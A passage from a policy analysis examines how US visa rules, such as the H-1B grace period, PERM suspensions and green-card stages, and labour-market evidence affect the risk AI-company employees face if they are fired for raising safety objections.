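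| I-140 that she filed for herself | The whole petition | Only once she has filed an I-485 |

A worker who is fired before filing Form I-485, the green card application, can keep at most her place in the queue. An Indian engineer with a ten-year-old priority date may have to leave the country just as quickly as a colleague who joined last year. She can keep waiting from India, but she needs an employer willing to offer her a job when her turn comes.

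The grace period comes from the same set of reforms as these protections. Galeano and Lopez described both in *DHS Proposes New Rule for Certain Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Programs Affecting Employment* when DHS first proposed them in 2015. Together, they let a worker keep her place in the queue and gave her time to find someone to continue the case. The 2026 proposal would remove the grace period but let her keep her place in the queue.

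### The adjustment memo

The pending I-485 is the only stage at which an employer-sponsored worker can lose her job and still have a right to stay. The USCIS memo of 21 May 2026, which restricted adjustment of status, threatened to keep many people from reaching that stage. An applicant turned away under the memo could still get a green card through a consulate abroad, but without the protection of a pending I-485, she would depend on her employer until she got her immigrant visa.

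For people in the long queues this could add years of dependence, since USCIS sometimes accepts the I-485 well before a green card is available. Samson reported that the administration soon played the memo down, so its practical effect so far seems smaller than its wording suggested. But adjustment has always been discretionary, so USCIS can accept an application and later refuse it. An applicant refused after her H-1B has lapsed may have no status to fall back on. A cautious worker would therefore keep her H-1B and her sponsor until the green card arrived.

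### The PERM suspension

On 8 October 2026 the government suspended eight companies from the PERM process: Microsoft, Adobe, Cognizant, Infosys, Tata, Wipro, HCL and Capgemini. It cited alleged fraud and a wish to make companies hire more Americans, according to a Reuters report in the Korea Times, *US suspends Microsoft, major IT firms from key green card program* (2026). Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said the department would not accept new applications from these companies or process their pending ones. Microsoft was the only leading AI developer on the list, which did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

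*U.S. freezes green card applications at Microsoft, Adobe and more* (Sellers, 2026) described sponsored workers as in limbo, but the effect of the suspension depends on how far each worker's application had progressed. If Microsoft hadn't yet filed for an engineer, she has no priority date, and every month of the suspension puts her a month further back in the queue. If it had filed, she has a date but can't move on to the I-140 that would let her keep it after leaving. If USCIS has already approved her I-140, she is past the suspended stage.

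H-1B workers in their fifth year have the most urgent problem. If a worker's fifth year ends during the suspension with nothing on file, her sixth will end before she can meet the 365-day rule for an extension. She could try one of the green card routes that don't need PERM. Otherwise she would have to move to a company that can still file, or leave the country.

The suspension therefore makes people depend on sponsorship for longer, but it may make them less dependent on these particular companies. Microsoft can no longer offer most of its foreign engineers progress towards a green card, so they have less reason to avoid upsetting the company. An engineer with a pending application has a harder choice, because she can't know when her case will progress but would abandon a priority date that may already be two years old if she left.

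### Whether the $100,000 fee could apply

A presidential proclamation that took effect in September 2025 imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions. Greenberg Traurig explained that the fee applied to cases that go through a consulate. A dismissed engineer who found a new sponsor within her 60 days could change employers without leaving the country, so her new employer wouldn't normally owe the fee. If she had to go abroad and return on a new petition, her next employer might have to pay it.

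Courts had blocked the $100,000 fee by the autumn of 2026, and Manifest Law reported that a federal judge had vacated it. While that ruling stands, a company doesn't have to pay the fee to hire a worker who leaves the country and comes back. If a higher court revived it, the fee would matter most if the grace period had also ended, because many more dismissed workers would then have to go abroad before they could start a new job. A company might pay the fee for a famous researcher, but would find it much harder to justify for a safety engineer three years out of her doctorate.

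### One dismissal, four outcomes

Suppose the engineer from San Francisco objects to the release of the model, and the company fires her on Friday 11 December 2026 and pays her only through that day. She has the same job, savings and family in each version below. If her status is temporary, her approved stay runs until 2028. The last column assumes DHS abolished the grace period before she was fired.

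| The engineer's position | Under current rules | Without the grace period |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No immigration deadline | No immigration deadline |
| H-1B, no green card application | Up to 9 February to have a new petition or other application filed, or leave; can work once a new employer files | Out of status from 12 December unless something is already on file; a new employer would usually have to bring her back from abroad |
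| H-1B, I-140 approved in 2016, still in the queue | The same deadline; keeps her priority date, and a new sponsor can extend her H-1B past six years | Out of status from 12 December; keeps her priority date, but usually has to leave before a new sponsor can use it |
| O-1 | Up to 9 February for a new petition or other application; can't work until USCIS approves a petition | Out of status from 12 December; a new employer would usually have to bring her back from abroad |

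A citizen who is fired loses her salary and perhaps some unvested shares. She can take six months to find the right job, live on savings, or spend months giving interviews about the company's model. She could also work for a non-profit that has never sponsored a visa.

If she has an H-1B and no green card application, she loses the same salary and has 60 days to replace it. She has to tell prospective employers almost at once that she needs a petition filed by 9 February, which weakens her position in negotiating pay. If a second company files on 5 February, she can start that day, and her husband and children can apply to extend their stay. If the offer comes on 15 February, it may be too late to change employers without leaving the country. Without a grace period, she would already be out of status on the Saturday morning after the meeting.

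The engineer with the 2016 approval has the same deadline, but she will keep her old priority date when a new employer files a PERM and I-140 for her. She can also apply for the compelling-circumstances permit if she does so by 9 February. Without the grace period, she would normally have to apply before losing the job. But after more than ten years in the country, she probably has more to give up, such as a house, and children who have never lived anywhere else. If she had been able to file an I-485 and it had been pending for 180 days, her position would have been much closer to the citizen's.

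A fired worker on an O-1 visa probably has an impressive record and may well get several job offers soon. But she can't start a new job until USCIS approves a petition, so she could go without pay for longer than an H-1B colleague who got an offer on the same day. A husband on the dependent status that goes with her O-1 isn't allowed to work. Without the grace period, she would usually have to wait abroad for the approval, though she would not face the $100,000 fee, which applied only to H-1B petitions.

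## How easily can a dismissed AI worker find another sponsor?

The main objection to the idea that a visa makes speaking out more dangerous is that AI companies compete hard for staff. If three companies would hire the San Francisco engineer within a month, losing her sponsor would mean little more than a few weeks' lost pay and some paperwork. The objection is probably right for a famous researcher, but it is weaker for a junior engineer and weaker still for someone whose last job ended in a quarrel over safety. Nobody appears to have measured how long dismissed AI workers take to find a new sponsor. The available evidence covers skilled visa holders in general, and most of it predates the current market.

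### Job changes before and after a green card

Critics of the H-1B programme have compared it to indentured servitude, and economists have tested the comparison by measuring how often visa holders change jobs. Hunt and Xie (2019), in *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?*, used the National Survey of College Graduates, a US government survey, and found that temporary visa holders changed jobs voluntarily about as often as natives with similar characteristics. But their rate jumped when they got permanent residence, which suggests that many had been waiting for a green card before moving. Wang (2021), in *US Permanent Residency, Job Mobility, and Earnings*, found the same jump by comparing workers with their own earlier records. Wang attributed it mainly to the employer-sponsored green card process, during which workers made fewer voluntary moves.

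*The Missing Margin* (Wright, 2026), a more recent study, matched LinkedIn career histories from 2005 to 2023 to visa records and found that the slowdown begins after the employer files for PERM. Before then, Indian H-1B workers changed employers about 0.25 times a year, compared with about 0.27 for natives and for H-1B workers from other countries (Wright left out Chinese workers). After the filing, the visa holders' rate fell by roughly a quarter, then partly recovered once they gained portability. Promotions and other moves within the company fell by 58% for Indians and 65% for the other visa holders. Wright's explanation is that a company has less reason to promote people who can't credibly threaten to leave. The size of this fall in internal moves is uncertain because it rests on self-reported job titles and on the 8% to 9% of workers whom Wright could observe both before and after filing.

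Depew, Norlander and Sorensen (2014), in *Inter-Firm Mobility and Return Migration Patterns of Skilled Guest Workers*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the workers they studied were far from tied to their firms. They had payroll records for about 70,000 workers whom six large Indian IT firms employed in the United States between 2003 and 2011. Of the 7,779 who had started early enough to be followed for six years, 36% left for another US employer and 50% went back to India. The records don't show where people went next, but a worker who left the firm and stayed in the country would almost always have needed a new sponsor. Workers paid 10% more had a quit rate about 9% lower. Wright cites this research as evidence that visa constraints reduce job switching, but Depew and colleagues didn't compare these workers with natives and stressed how much they moved.

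The green card process explains much of the disagreement. Depew and colleagues noted that in 2008 the ten largest outsourcing firms sponsored only 6% as many workers for permanent residence as for H-1Bs, compared with 64% at Microsoft, Google and similar companies. An employee of an Indian IT firm usually had no place in the green card queue to lose, so he could leave as soon as another company would file for him. Someone at Google with a pending PERM application had a good reason to stay.

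Canada has a stricter version of this arrangement, with "closed" visas that effectively tie a worker to one employer. *The Labor Market Return to Permanent Residency* (Kroft, Norwich and colleagues, 2026) used Canadian employment and visa records from 2004 to 2014 and found that permanent residence raised the rate of job switching by 21.7 percentage points. That figure compares permanent residents with similar workers still on restricted visas over the first three years, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The effect on an AI researcher in California is probably smaller, because the study also covers low-skilled workers and Canada's closed visas have no equivalent of H-1B portability.

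These studies all cover people who chose whether to change jobs, but a dismissed engineer has no such choice. In *Permanent Residency and the Job Mobility of High-Skilled Immigrants*, an earlier summary of the same research, Wang distinguished two reasons why visa holders stay in their jobs. Workers don't want to lose their place in the green card line, and other employers don't want the cost of sponsoring them. Only the employers' reluctance affects how fast a fired engineer finds work. Hunt and Xie's result is mildly encouraging here, since visa holders could hardly have changed jobs as often as natives if most employers had refused to sponsor them. But the payroll records show that during the recession that began in 2007, fewer of the Indian workers left for other US employers and more of them went home.

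### Pay and employers' power

Employers have less need to pay workers well when those workers can't easily leave, so several economists have looked for this effect in wages. In *The Value of an Employment-Based Green Card* (2011), Mukhopadhyay and Oxborrow used a survey of new legal immigrants and found that employer-sponsored workers gained about $11,860 a year after getting permanent residence, according to University of Nevada, Reno's *What is the value of a green card?* Depew and colleagues put the gain in this and a similar study at 20% to 25%. Wang estimated that being locked into a job lowered men's earnings by only 4.7%, but this isolates the effect of being unable to move, while the larger figure includes everything that changed with the green card. In Canada, Kroft and colleagues found a gain of 5.7% after three years, more than half of it from workers moving to better-paying firms.

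Researchers disagree more sharply about how visa holders' pay compares with that of natives. Borjas (2026), in *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand*, combined the wages stated in H-1B petitions with census survey data and found that H-1B workers earn about 15% less than comparable natives. The economists He and Ozimek objected that the gap shrinks by about half after adjusting for inflation. Borjas replied in City Journal's *The H-1B Wage Gap Really Is That Large* that the original estimate already adjusted for inflation, and a later revision put the gap at 15.5%. Clemens (2026), in *Immigrant-Native Wage Gaps and Immigration Tariffs*, re-examined the same data and called the estimate substantially biased. *Are College Graduate Immigrants on Work Visas Cheaper than Natives* (2021), which used four rounds of the graduate survey, had earlier concluded that skilled visa holders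 were not cheap labour.

High pay does not prove that a dismissed AI worker could easily find another sponsor. In a review of research on employers' power over wages, Dube and Naidu (2026) warned that it is difficult to work out from pay how readily workers would leave, because companies set wages in so many different ways. An AI company may pay an engineer $400,000 because its rivals would otherwise hire her, but she may still have only a handful of possible sponsors if she wants to keep doing the same work.

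Borjas also reported that only 9.4% of H-1B workers switch jobs in a year. American Compass, an advocacy group critical of the programme, contrasts this with the 20% to 25% rate at which similar American workers leave their jobs. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because counts of people leaving jobs normally include those who are laid off or stop working. Wright found much higher rates for H-1B workers, but studied only people with at least three jobs on their profiles, which favours those who move often.

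### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

The layoffs of tens of thousands of people at large technology companies in late 2022 and early 2023 are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when sponsored workers lose their jobs involuntarily. The Economic Policy Institute's *Tech and outsourcing companies continue to exploit the H-1B visa program* counted at least 85,000 completed or imminent job cuts at the 30 largest H-1B employers, and said the H-1B workers among those laid off probably numbered in the thousands. EIG Law's *Tech Layoffs Hit H1B Visa Workers Hard* reported industry guesses that tens of thousands of temporary visa holders were laid off nationwide, but said there was no reliable way to track them.

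The most reassuring statistic from this period is that over 90% of laid-off "immigrants" found a job in the United States and avoided deportation. It comes from *What Happens When a Foreign Worker Gets Laid Off?* (2023), an analysis by Revelio Labs, a company that compiles workforce data from public sources. Two months later, in *90% of laid-off H-1B visa holders were able to find new work* (2023), Revelio Labs' chief executive, Zweig, gave the same figure for H-1B holders and wrote that they had found jobs that met the programme's criteria.

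That change of wording matters because an immigrant may be a citizen or green card holder, who faces no deadline. Revelio Labs did not publish its sample size or explain how it distinguished visa holders from other immigrants. It also gave no time limit for finding a job, so someone who found one after five months, perhaps after switching to a spouse's visa, would count as a success. So would someone who never needed a sponsor.

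Revelio Labs also found that immigrants spent ten fewer days between jobs than natives, and attributed this to the 60-day rule. The average covers only completed moves within the United States, so it leaves out people who gave up and went home. If the deadline removed the slowest searchers from the data, it would lower the average even if visa holders were no better at finding work. The analysis covered everyone who left companies that had made layoffs, so it may include people who resigned with another job already arranged.

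Other figures from the same months make it hard to believe that 90% of visa holders found a job within the deadline. Revelio Labs' *You Got Laid Off. What's Next?* reported that over 70% of all laid-off workers had found a job within three months. *Laid-Off Tech Workers Finding New Jobs Quickly* (Maurer, 2023) summarised a ZipRecruiter survey of technology workers, in which 79% had a job within three months and nearly 40% within one. Visa holders had strong reasons to search harder, and Revelio Labs found them more willing to move to another state. But to reach 90% in two months, they would have had to do much better than other workers while applying to fewer employers.

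The DHS figure of 6% is no better a guide, because its total includes people who resigned to take another job. Most laid-off visa holders who wanted to stay probably found work in 2022 and 2023, but the share who found it in time is unknown.

### The market in 2026

The objection looks strongest at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose H-1B filings rose sharply in early 2026. An engineer fired by one could apply to the other, which is hiring quickly and has lawyers who file these petitions every week.

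Outside the leading AI companies, the signs are worse. *‘Do not interview people on work visas’* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a September 2026 Reddit post by an H-1B software engineer with five years' experience, who wrote that at least nine applications or interviews had stopped once the employer learned that a visa transfer would be needed. In the replies, one commenter who claimed to interview candidates at a Fortune 500 company wrote that managers had told interviewers not to see visa holders for new full-time jobs. Other commenters said they had heard the same, some from recruiters. Nobody has verified these accounts, and people with bad experiences are more likely to post. Several commenters blamed a glut of laid-off programmers, which gives employers plenty of candidates who need no visa paperwork.

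The commenter added that the company still fully supported its existing visa holders, with extensions and green cards. If many companies behave this way, sponsored workers are fairly secure while employed, but other employers won't consider them if they lose their jobs. They would then depend more on their current employer, even though it had done nothing to them.

Some recruiters are reluctant to sponsor a dismissed worker even though the $100,000 fee did not normally apply to someone changing employers inside the country. They may not know that, or may not trust the rules to stay the same until the petition is approved. Bramwell (2026), in *H-1B Visa Workers are Fed Up and Abandoning American Tech Jobs*, reported that new fees and long delays were pushing some employees of companies like Google and IBM to leave the country while they still had sponsors.

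None of this evidence includes a job-finding rate for AI staff. A hiring freeze at an insurance company probably matters little to a researcher whom several companies have already tried to recruit. The Reddit complaints are more relevant to an engineer who builds internal tools at an AI company, because she is competing in the ordinary software market.

### Why a dispute is worse than a layoff

Recruiters learn little about a worker from a mass layoff, but they will want to know why a company fired a single engineer a week after she objected to a release. Her manager may refuse to give a reference, or may give only her job title and dates. If she explains what happened, she has to describe a confidential safety dispute to a company that may have similar disputes of its own. Some employers would admire her for objecting, but she has to find one within weeks, while a citizen with savings could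 wait longer.

There are also few leading AI companies, and their staff know one another. If a dismissed worker tested frontier models for dangerous behaviour, perhaps a dozen organisations do comparable work, and some of the non-profits among them may never have sponsored anyone. She could keep her H-1B by leaving that field, for example if a bank sponsored her as a software engineer in a job that required her degree. That would let her stay in the United States, but she would lose the career she had been trying to protect, and the AI industry would lose someone willing to object.

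A dismissed AI worker is in one respect better off than the tech workers laid off in 2022, because she isn't job hunting at the same time as thousands of colleagues. In Reason's *Foreign Workers Are Losing Their Tech Jobs*, a laid-off visa holder called Sam said that Amazon had frozen hiring and Google was hiring very selectively. An engineer fired by a growing AI company in 2026 may find its rivals still hiring.

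The paperwork shortens her search whatever the job market is like. Sam estimated that a transfer takes about 15 days, which leaves about 45 of the 60 days for finding a job. BAL's *Impact of layoffs on H-1B, other nonimmigrant visa holders felt across country* explains that once the new employer has filed a petition, unlawful presence does not accumulate until USCIS decides. An offer that arrives on day 55 could still come too late if the employer's lawyers need two weeks to file.

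### A simple model of the search

Let *h* be the chance that a dismissed worker finds a new sponsor in any one month. If *h* stays the same from month to month, the chance that she still has no sponsor is 1 − *h* after one month and (1 − *h*)² after two. The percentages below are illustrative and don't estimate any real group's prospects. The third column allows 15 days for preparing the petition.

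| Monthly chance of landing a sponsor (*h*) | No sponsor after 2 months | No sponsor after 1.5 months | Out of status first, if there is no grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 72% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 46% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 16% | 25% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 9% | 100% |

A monthly chance (*h*) of 0.4 is close to the rate at which technology workers found jobs in early 2023. ZipRecruiter's figure of 79% within three months implies a monthly chance of about 0.41, and Revelio Labs' figure of 70% for all laid-off workers implies about a third. These are chances of finding any job, and a job with a sponsor is harder to find. *h* would have to be about 0.68 for 90% of visa holders to find a sponsor within two months. If it were one third, reaching 90% would take nearly six months, which is another reason to doubt that the 90% figure describes people who met the deadline.

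The objection about demand is, in effect, that *h* is high for AI researchers. If *h* is 0.8, only 4% of them would fail to find a sponsor in time. But if a dispute halves a researcher's *h* to 0.4, her risk of failing rises ninefold, to 36%. Using an average *h* can also understate the risk. If half of a company's sponsored staff have an *h* of 0.8 and the other half 0.4, 20% of them would fail if they all lost their jobs, although the average *h* of 0.6 suggests 16%. Nine in ten of those who failed would be from the group with an *h* of 0.4.

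In the model, a visa also increases *L*, the loss a worker expects if the company fires her for speaking. Let *D* be what she and her family would lose by having to leave the country. Her visa then adds (1 − *h*)² × *D* to what a citizen would lose, which is 4% of *D* at *h* = 0.8 and 36% at *h* = 0.4. This leaves out what she gives up by taking the first job she can get. It also assumes that *h* is the same every month, although the best-connected people find jobs early and those still looking in week seven may have worse prospects than they had in week one.

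Without a grace period, the number of months she has to search falls from two to zero, so her chance of not finding a sponsor in time is (1 − *h*)⁰, which equals 1 for any *h*. A researcher with an 80% chance of finding a sponsor within a month and a colleague with a 20% chance would both be out of status the day after an unexpected dismissal. The first would probably still find a job sooner, but too late to keep his status. High demand for AI researchers protects them only if they have time to find a new sponsor, and the DHS proposal would take that time away.

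Paid notice could restore some of the lost search time if the government treated the notice period as employment. With one month's notice and no grace period, the chance of not finding a sponsor in time would be 60% at *h* = 0.4 and 20% at *h* = 0.8. A company is more likely to offer that month to staff it lays off than to an engineer it fires for objecting to a release.

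## Do workers on visas complain, organise and dissent less?

Fear of deportation stops some workers from reporting dangerous conditions. The best evidence comes from farms, factories and building sites, where many workers had no legal status. Union members at technology companies have said that colleagues on visas are afraid to make demands. The claim that visas keep staff at the leading AI companies quiet about safety rests mostly on reasoning about what those staff could lose.

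### Immigration enforcement and safety complaints

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, depends on workers to report hazards. In 2016 it could inspect less than 1% of the eight million workplaces it regulated, and worker complaints prompted 19% of its inspections between 2006 and 2016. In *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, Grittner and Johnson (2020) used OSHA's records to test whether the threat of deportation makes workers complain less.

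They had no data on who worked at each site, so they first used census surveys to estimate the Hispanic share of the workforce in each industry in each county. Where that share was higher, serious injuries were more common but complaints were rarer. The shortfall in complaints was larger when they used the share of non-citizens instead. They found no such mismatch for Black workers. Where the Black share was higher, complaints and injuries were both slightly lower.

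A comparison like this can't show that fear was the cause. Hispanic workers might have complained less because they spoke little English or didn't know how to file a complaint. So Grittner and Johnson looked at what happened when the risk of deportation changed. Under a programme called Secure Communities, immigration authorities received the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested. The government lacked the scanners and staff to start everywhere at once, so the programme began in one Texas county in October 2008 and reached the last counties by January 2013.

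The staggered start let them make several comparisons together. They compared counties that had joined with counties that hadn't yet, the same counties before and after joining, and industries with many Hispanic workers with industries that had few. They covered agriculture, construction and manufacturing from 2003 to 2016. Leaving out the controls, they estimated this equation:

change in complaints ≈ *a* × *S* + *b* × *S* × *H*

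Here *S* is the fraction of the year in which the programme was running in a county, and *H* is the Hispanic share of the workforce, from 0 to 1. The number *a* is the programme's effect where there were no Hispanic workers, and *b* is the extra effect as their share rose. In the main sample, *a* was 0.003, practically zero, and *b* was −0.18. If a third of an industry's workers in a county were Hispanic, complaints would therefore have fallen by about 6%.

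| Effect of Secure Communities | Main sample | Larger workforces only |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints, all-Hispanic workforce compared with none | −18% | −32% |
| Complaints, top fifth by Hispanic share compared with the rest | −9% | −14% |
| Serious injuries, all-Hispanic workforce compared with none | +16% | +30% |
| Serious injuries, top fifth compared with the rest | +4% | +7% |

The "larger workforces" column covers industries with at least 500 workers in a county, where the surveys measured the Hispanic share more accurately. Grittner and Johnson think these figures are closer to the truth. The comparisons with an all-Hispanic workforce are extrapolations, since no industry in any county had one. The top fifth, where about a third of workers were Hispanic on average, is an observed group.

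Injuries rose while complaints fell, and OSHA inspectors found more violations at workplaces with more Hispanic workers, so safer workplaces don't explain the fall in complaints. Employers seem to have spent less on safety once they expected fewer complaints.

The evidence on injuries is somewhat weaker than the evidence on complaints. Part of the 16% comes from a fall in injuries where there were no Hispanic workers, perhaps because the programme reduced employment in risky jobs. The estimated rise for an all-Hispanic workforce alone was 11%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

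The programme had no effect on complaints or injuries where a union represented the workers. Grittner and Johnson attribute this to unions letting workers complain anonymously. Unions also tell workers about their rights and protect them from retaliation, so anonymity may be only part of the reason.

*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021), a later version of the paper, reached the same conclusions. Hazards, a workplace safety magazine, reported that it found a 50% fall in complaints at workplaces with many Hispanic workers, far more than in the 2020 draft, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Rutgers' *Driving Low-wage Immigrant Workers Out of the Labor Market Hurts Everyone* (2025) cites research on the same programme that found a 127% increase in minimum wage violations against Hispanic workers. Employers may have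 underpaid workers more often because they expected fewer complaints about pay as well, but workers with fewer other jobs to go to would also have had to accept worse terms.

Paula Flores, a Mexican farmworker in California, told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that if supervisors threatened workers with immigration action, "nobody would report anything". She was speaking hypothetically and had no complaint about her own job. CLASP (2026), an anti-poverty group, argued that frightened workers file fewer complaints, organise less and are less likely to leave abusive employers.

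Some people complain despite the danger. The In These Times article *Trump's Assault on Immigrants Hurts U.S.-Born Workers, Too* describes a janitor in Minnesota who accused a county's contractors of wage theft. Immigration authorities detained him in late 2025 and began deportation proceedings. By then he had helped change the county's policy and campaigned in a similar case in which more than 70 workers received nearly $400,000 in back pay.

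### What carries over to an AI engineer

Unlike a farmworker who crossed the border without papers, the safety engineer in San Francisco is in the country lawfully and earns a high salary, and the government already knows where she works. The 18% and 32% figures are therefore not estimates of how much an H-1B would reduce her willingness to speak out.

Undocumented workers and H-1B holders also face different threats. The workers who stopped complaining to OSHA seem to have feared contact with the government itself, even though OSHA is separate from the immigration authorities and tries to hide a complainant's name from the employer. They had some reason to. In July 2005, immigration agents posing as OSHA officials called construction workers at an air force base in North Carolina to a compulsory safety meeting, then arrested those who were undocumented. Complaints from the state's workplaces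 with many Hispanic workers dropped sharply afterwards, while those from other workplaces hardly changed. An H-1B holder's main danger is that her employer will fire her and her status will end as a result, so the kind of confidential report to a regulator that undocumented workers feared might be her safest option.

An engineer who reports a faulty safety test mostly protects strangers, whereas a factory worker who reports an unguarded machine may save his own hand. Grittner and Johnson note that even ordinary workplaces get too few complaints, because the person who complains takes the risk while co-workers share the benefit. The benefit of reporting a dangerous AI model could be spread over millions of people, which makes it even more tempting to wait for a colleague to do it. But many safety researchers chose the work because they care about those people. In the simple model, where an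 employee speaks if *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, their benefit from speaking, *B*, may therefore be much higher than a factory worker's.

Two findings probably do carry over to AI companies. First, workers were still afraid to complain to OSHA even though US law already forbade employers to punish them for it, though Grittner and Johnson describe enforcement of that ban as practically non-existent. Second, employers responded to workers' reluctance to complain. A manager who knows that nobody on a team is likely to object has less reason to delay a release and fix the test.

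The second effect should be smaller at an AI company, because visa holders usually work beside citizens and permanent residents who could raise the same concern. But those colleagues can only report what they know about, so they are little help if the only two people who understand how a particular test works both need a visa sponsor.

### How rarely H-1B workers complain

Official data on complaints by H-1B workers are old and concern pay and conditions. The Labor Department received 1,026 complaints against H-1B employers in the six years to fiscal 2005, or about 171 a year. That total comes from CRN's *GAO*, a trade-press report on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The audit found that both complaints and violations increased over the period. The back wages that the department ordered employers to pay rose from $1.2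 million for 226 H-1B workers in fiscal 2000 to $5.2 million for 604 in fiscal 2005.

A complaint rate would be more useful than a total, but nobody could calculate one. GAO's 2011 report *H-1B Visa Program* explains that the Department of Homeland Security didn't know how many H-1B workers were in the country. Several agencies held parts of the data in systems that were hard to link and had no common identifier for each person. If there had been 300,000 H-1B workers, 171 complaints a year would have meant about one for every 1,750 workers.

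That sounds low, but there is nothing obvious to compare it with. The complaints concern rules that apply only to employers of H-1B workers, so there is no matching rate for similar workers who are citizens. Some of the complaints may also have come from people who weren't on H-1Bs.

The low number of complaints could mean that workers were afraid, that few employers broke the rules, or that workers didn't know the rules. GAO found some sign of unreported violations in the Labor Department's files. The department had certified 3,229 applications in which the stated wage was below the going rate for the occupation, three times the number of complaints in six years. GAO called this a small percentage of all applications, and some of these employers may never have hired the worker.

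The Economic Policy Institute says that fear keeps H-1B workers from complaining. Until recently, it says, the department investigated H-1B employers only after a worker complained, and workers are "understandably afraid to complain" because the employer controls their visa status. Gitau and colleagues make the same inference about AI staff, and it is plausible for the same reasons. But a system that waits for complaints can't test it, because an employer may have no complaints on record either because it is honest or because the workers it cheats are too afraid to report it.

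The department has since launched Project Firewall, under which the Labor Secretary can investigate without a complaint if there is reasonable cause to suspect a violation. If investigators often find serious violations at companies where nobody had complained, a low number of complaints would be weak evidence that a company follows the rules. But the department won't choose companies at random, so its findings would overstate how common violations are.

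We can infer little from this about a safety researcher at an AI company, who is unlikely to earn less than the going rate. An underpaid programmer at an outsourcing firm has a personal grievance, a clear breach of the rules to report and a government office that handles such cases. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have none of these.

### Visa holders at Google

The most detailed account of how visa holders figure in organising at a large technology company concerns Google. In January 2023 its parent company, Alphabet, announced 12,000 job cuts. Fortune (2023) reported that almost 1,400 employees signed an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for extra support, among other things, for people who stood to lose their right to live in the country along with their job.

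The Alphabet Workers Union launched a campaign over the layoffs in January 2025. It asked for guaranteed severance pay, an end to quotas in performance ratings, and voluntary redundancy offers before compulsory layoffs. In September 2025 it added a fourth demand, "severance as leave". Under this demand, according to the union's *Googlers for Job Security*, laid-off workers could choose to stay on the payroll for the period their severance covered instead of taking a lump sum.

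Taking severance as paid leave would be worth little to most citizens but a great deal to a visa holder. The 60 days she has to find a new sponsor normally start only when her wages stop, so three months of leave could give her five months to search. It would cost the company little more than a lump sum, apart from continued benefits such as health insurance. But the demand applies only to layoffs. An engineer whom Google fired for criticising a product would probably get no severance to convert.

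The union gave its reasons at a press conference outside Google's New York offices on 22 September 2025, three days after President Trump signed the proclamation imposing the $100,000 H-1B fee. Alphabet Workers Union's *Unionized Google Tech Workers Speak Out Against Trump Admin’s H-1B Proclamation* (2025) quotes Lu Liu, a software engineer, who said the union had added the demand after hearing from colleagues on H-1Bs who feared losing their legal status. Tim Traversy, another engineer, who described himself as an American citizen, said he knew from colleagues on visas that they feared retaliation if they asked to be treated fairly.

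Traversy's statement is valuable because it describes fear of retaliation by the employer, which the studies of farms and building sites can't separate from fear of the government. But it is second-hand, and he didn't say how many colleagues had told him this or whether any had dropped a particular complaint because of it. A union trying to recruit members also has an interest in presenting workers as frightened and in need of support.

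Another speaker, a former H-1B holder from China, had been a permanent resident since 2017, according to HR Grapevine (2025). He and Traversy were both speaking for workers on visas, but neither was on one. We would expect this if visa holders were afraid to appear in public, though a union might also choose its most experienced speakers, who are more likely to have green cards.

The campaign's petition still grew, from about 400 signatures at its launch to more than 3,800 by April 2026. KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) reported 4,500 signatures by 16 July, when union members took the petition to Google's headquarters in California. These totals don't distinguish visa holders from citizens, so they can't show whether visa holders were less likely to sign. The union could find out by asking signatories for their immigration status and comparing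 the share on visas with the share in Google's workforce, but some people would be reluctant to answer.

Google met part of one demand. By April 2026 it had offered voluntary exit packages to more than 70,000 employees, and the union quoted Pichai as saying that the company introduced them after listening to staff. It had not met the other three demands, including severance as leave, which the July petition requested again. Pichai didn't meet the delegation in July, though union leaders described a productive conversation with a member of his staff. Quartz (2026) reported that workers also visited the offices of three other executives, found none of them in and pushed copies of the petition under their doors. Google did not respond to KQED's request for comment.

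The concession helps visa holders less than almost anyone else. An employee with a green card can take the money and look for work without a deadline, but a visa holder who accepts the package has to find another sponsor before the grace period runs out. Visa holders who stay may still benefit if enough colleagues volunteer to leave that compulsory layoffs become unnecessary.

The union's president, Parul Koul, told NPR that the government's tougher checks on visa holders had made supporting H-1B staff more urgent. Allyn (2025), in *Apple, Google tell workers on visas to avoid leaving the U.S*, reported that law firms working with Apple and Google were warning some staff against foreign travel because a visa appointment could leave them stuck abroad for months. Their employers were giving them immigration advice while the union was asking them to pressure one of those employers. Some may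 have preferred not to get involved.

Grittner and Johnson's result for unionised workplaces offers some hope, because a union can raise a complaint without naming the person who first made it. This is roughly what happened when visa holders told colleagues about their fears and the union turned them into a demand. But the Alphabet Workers Union is small, with about 1,400 members according to Quartz, compared with Alphabet's global workforce of nearly 191,000. The union has also used this campaign to seek job security, so it remains unclear whether visa holders would trust it with a confidential concern about an AI model.

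### Staying at Twitter

Twitter is the best-known example of visa holders staying at a company while many of their colleagues left. In November 2022, soon after buying it, Elon Musk told employees to commit to an "extremely hardcore" way of working or leave with three months' severance. Hundreds chose to leave. News reports described visa holders who felt they had to stay because they couldn't risk losing their sponsor during a wave of technology layoffs.

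Such accounts fit economists' finding that people change jobs more often after getting green cards. But they don't show whether visa holders who stayed at Twitter then argued less than citizens who stayed. Visa holders found it harder to reject Musk's terms by leaving. Somebody who can't easily leave may have more reason to argue for changes from inside, unless arguing is likely to get her fired. That may well have been likely at Twitter, since Musk had publicly dismissed employees who criticised him.

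### The claim about AI companies

The claim that visas silence AI staff comes mainly from a July 2026 analysis by Gitau and colleagues for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and another non-profit. AIWI helps AI company insiders find lawyers and lets them put anonymous questions to experts. If visa holders at these companies often kept quiet for fear of losing their status, AIWI would be a likely place for them to say so.

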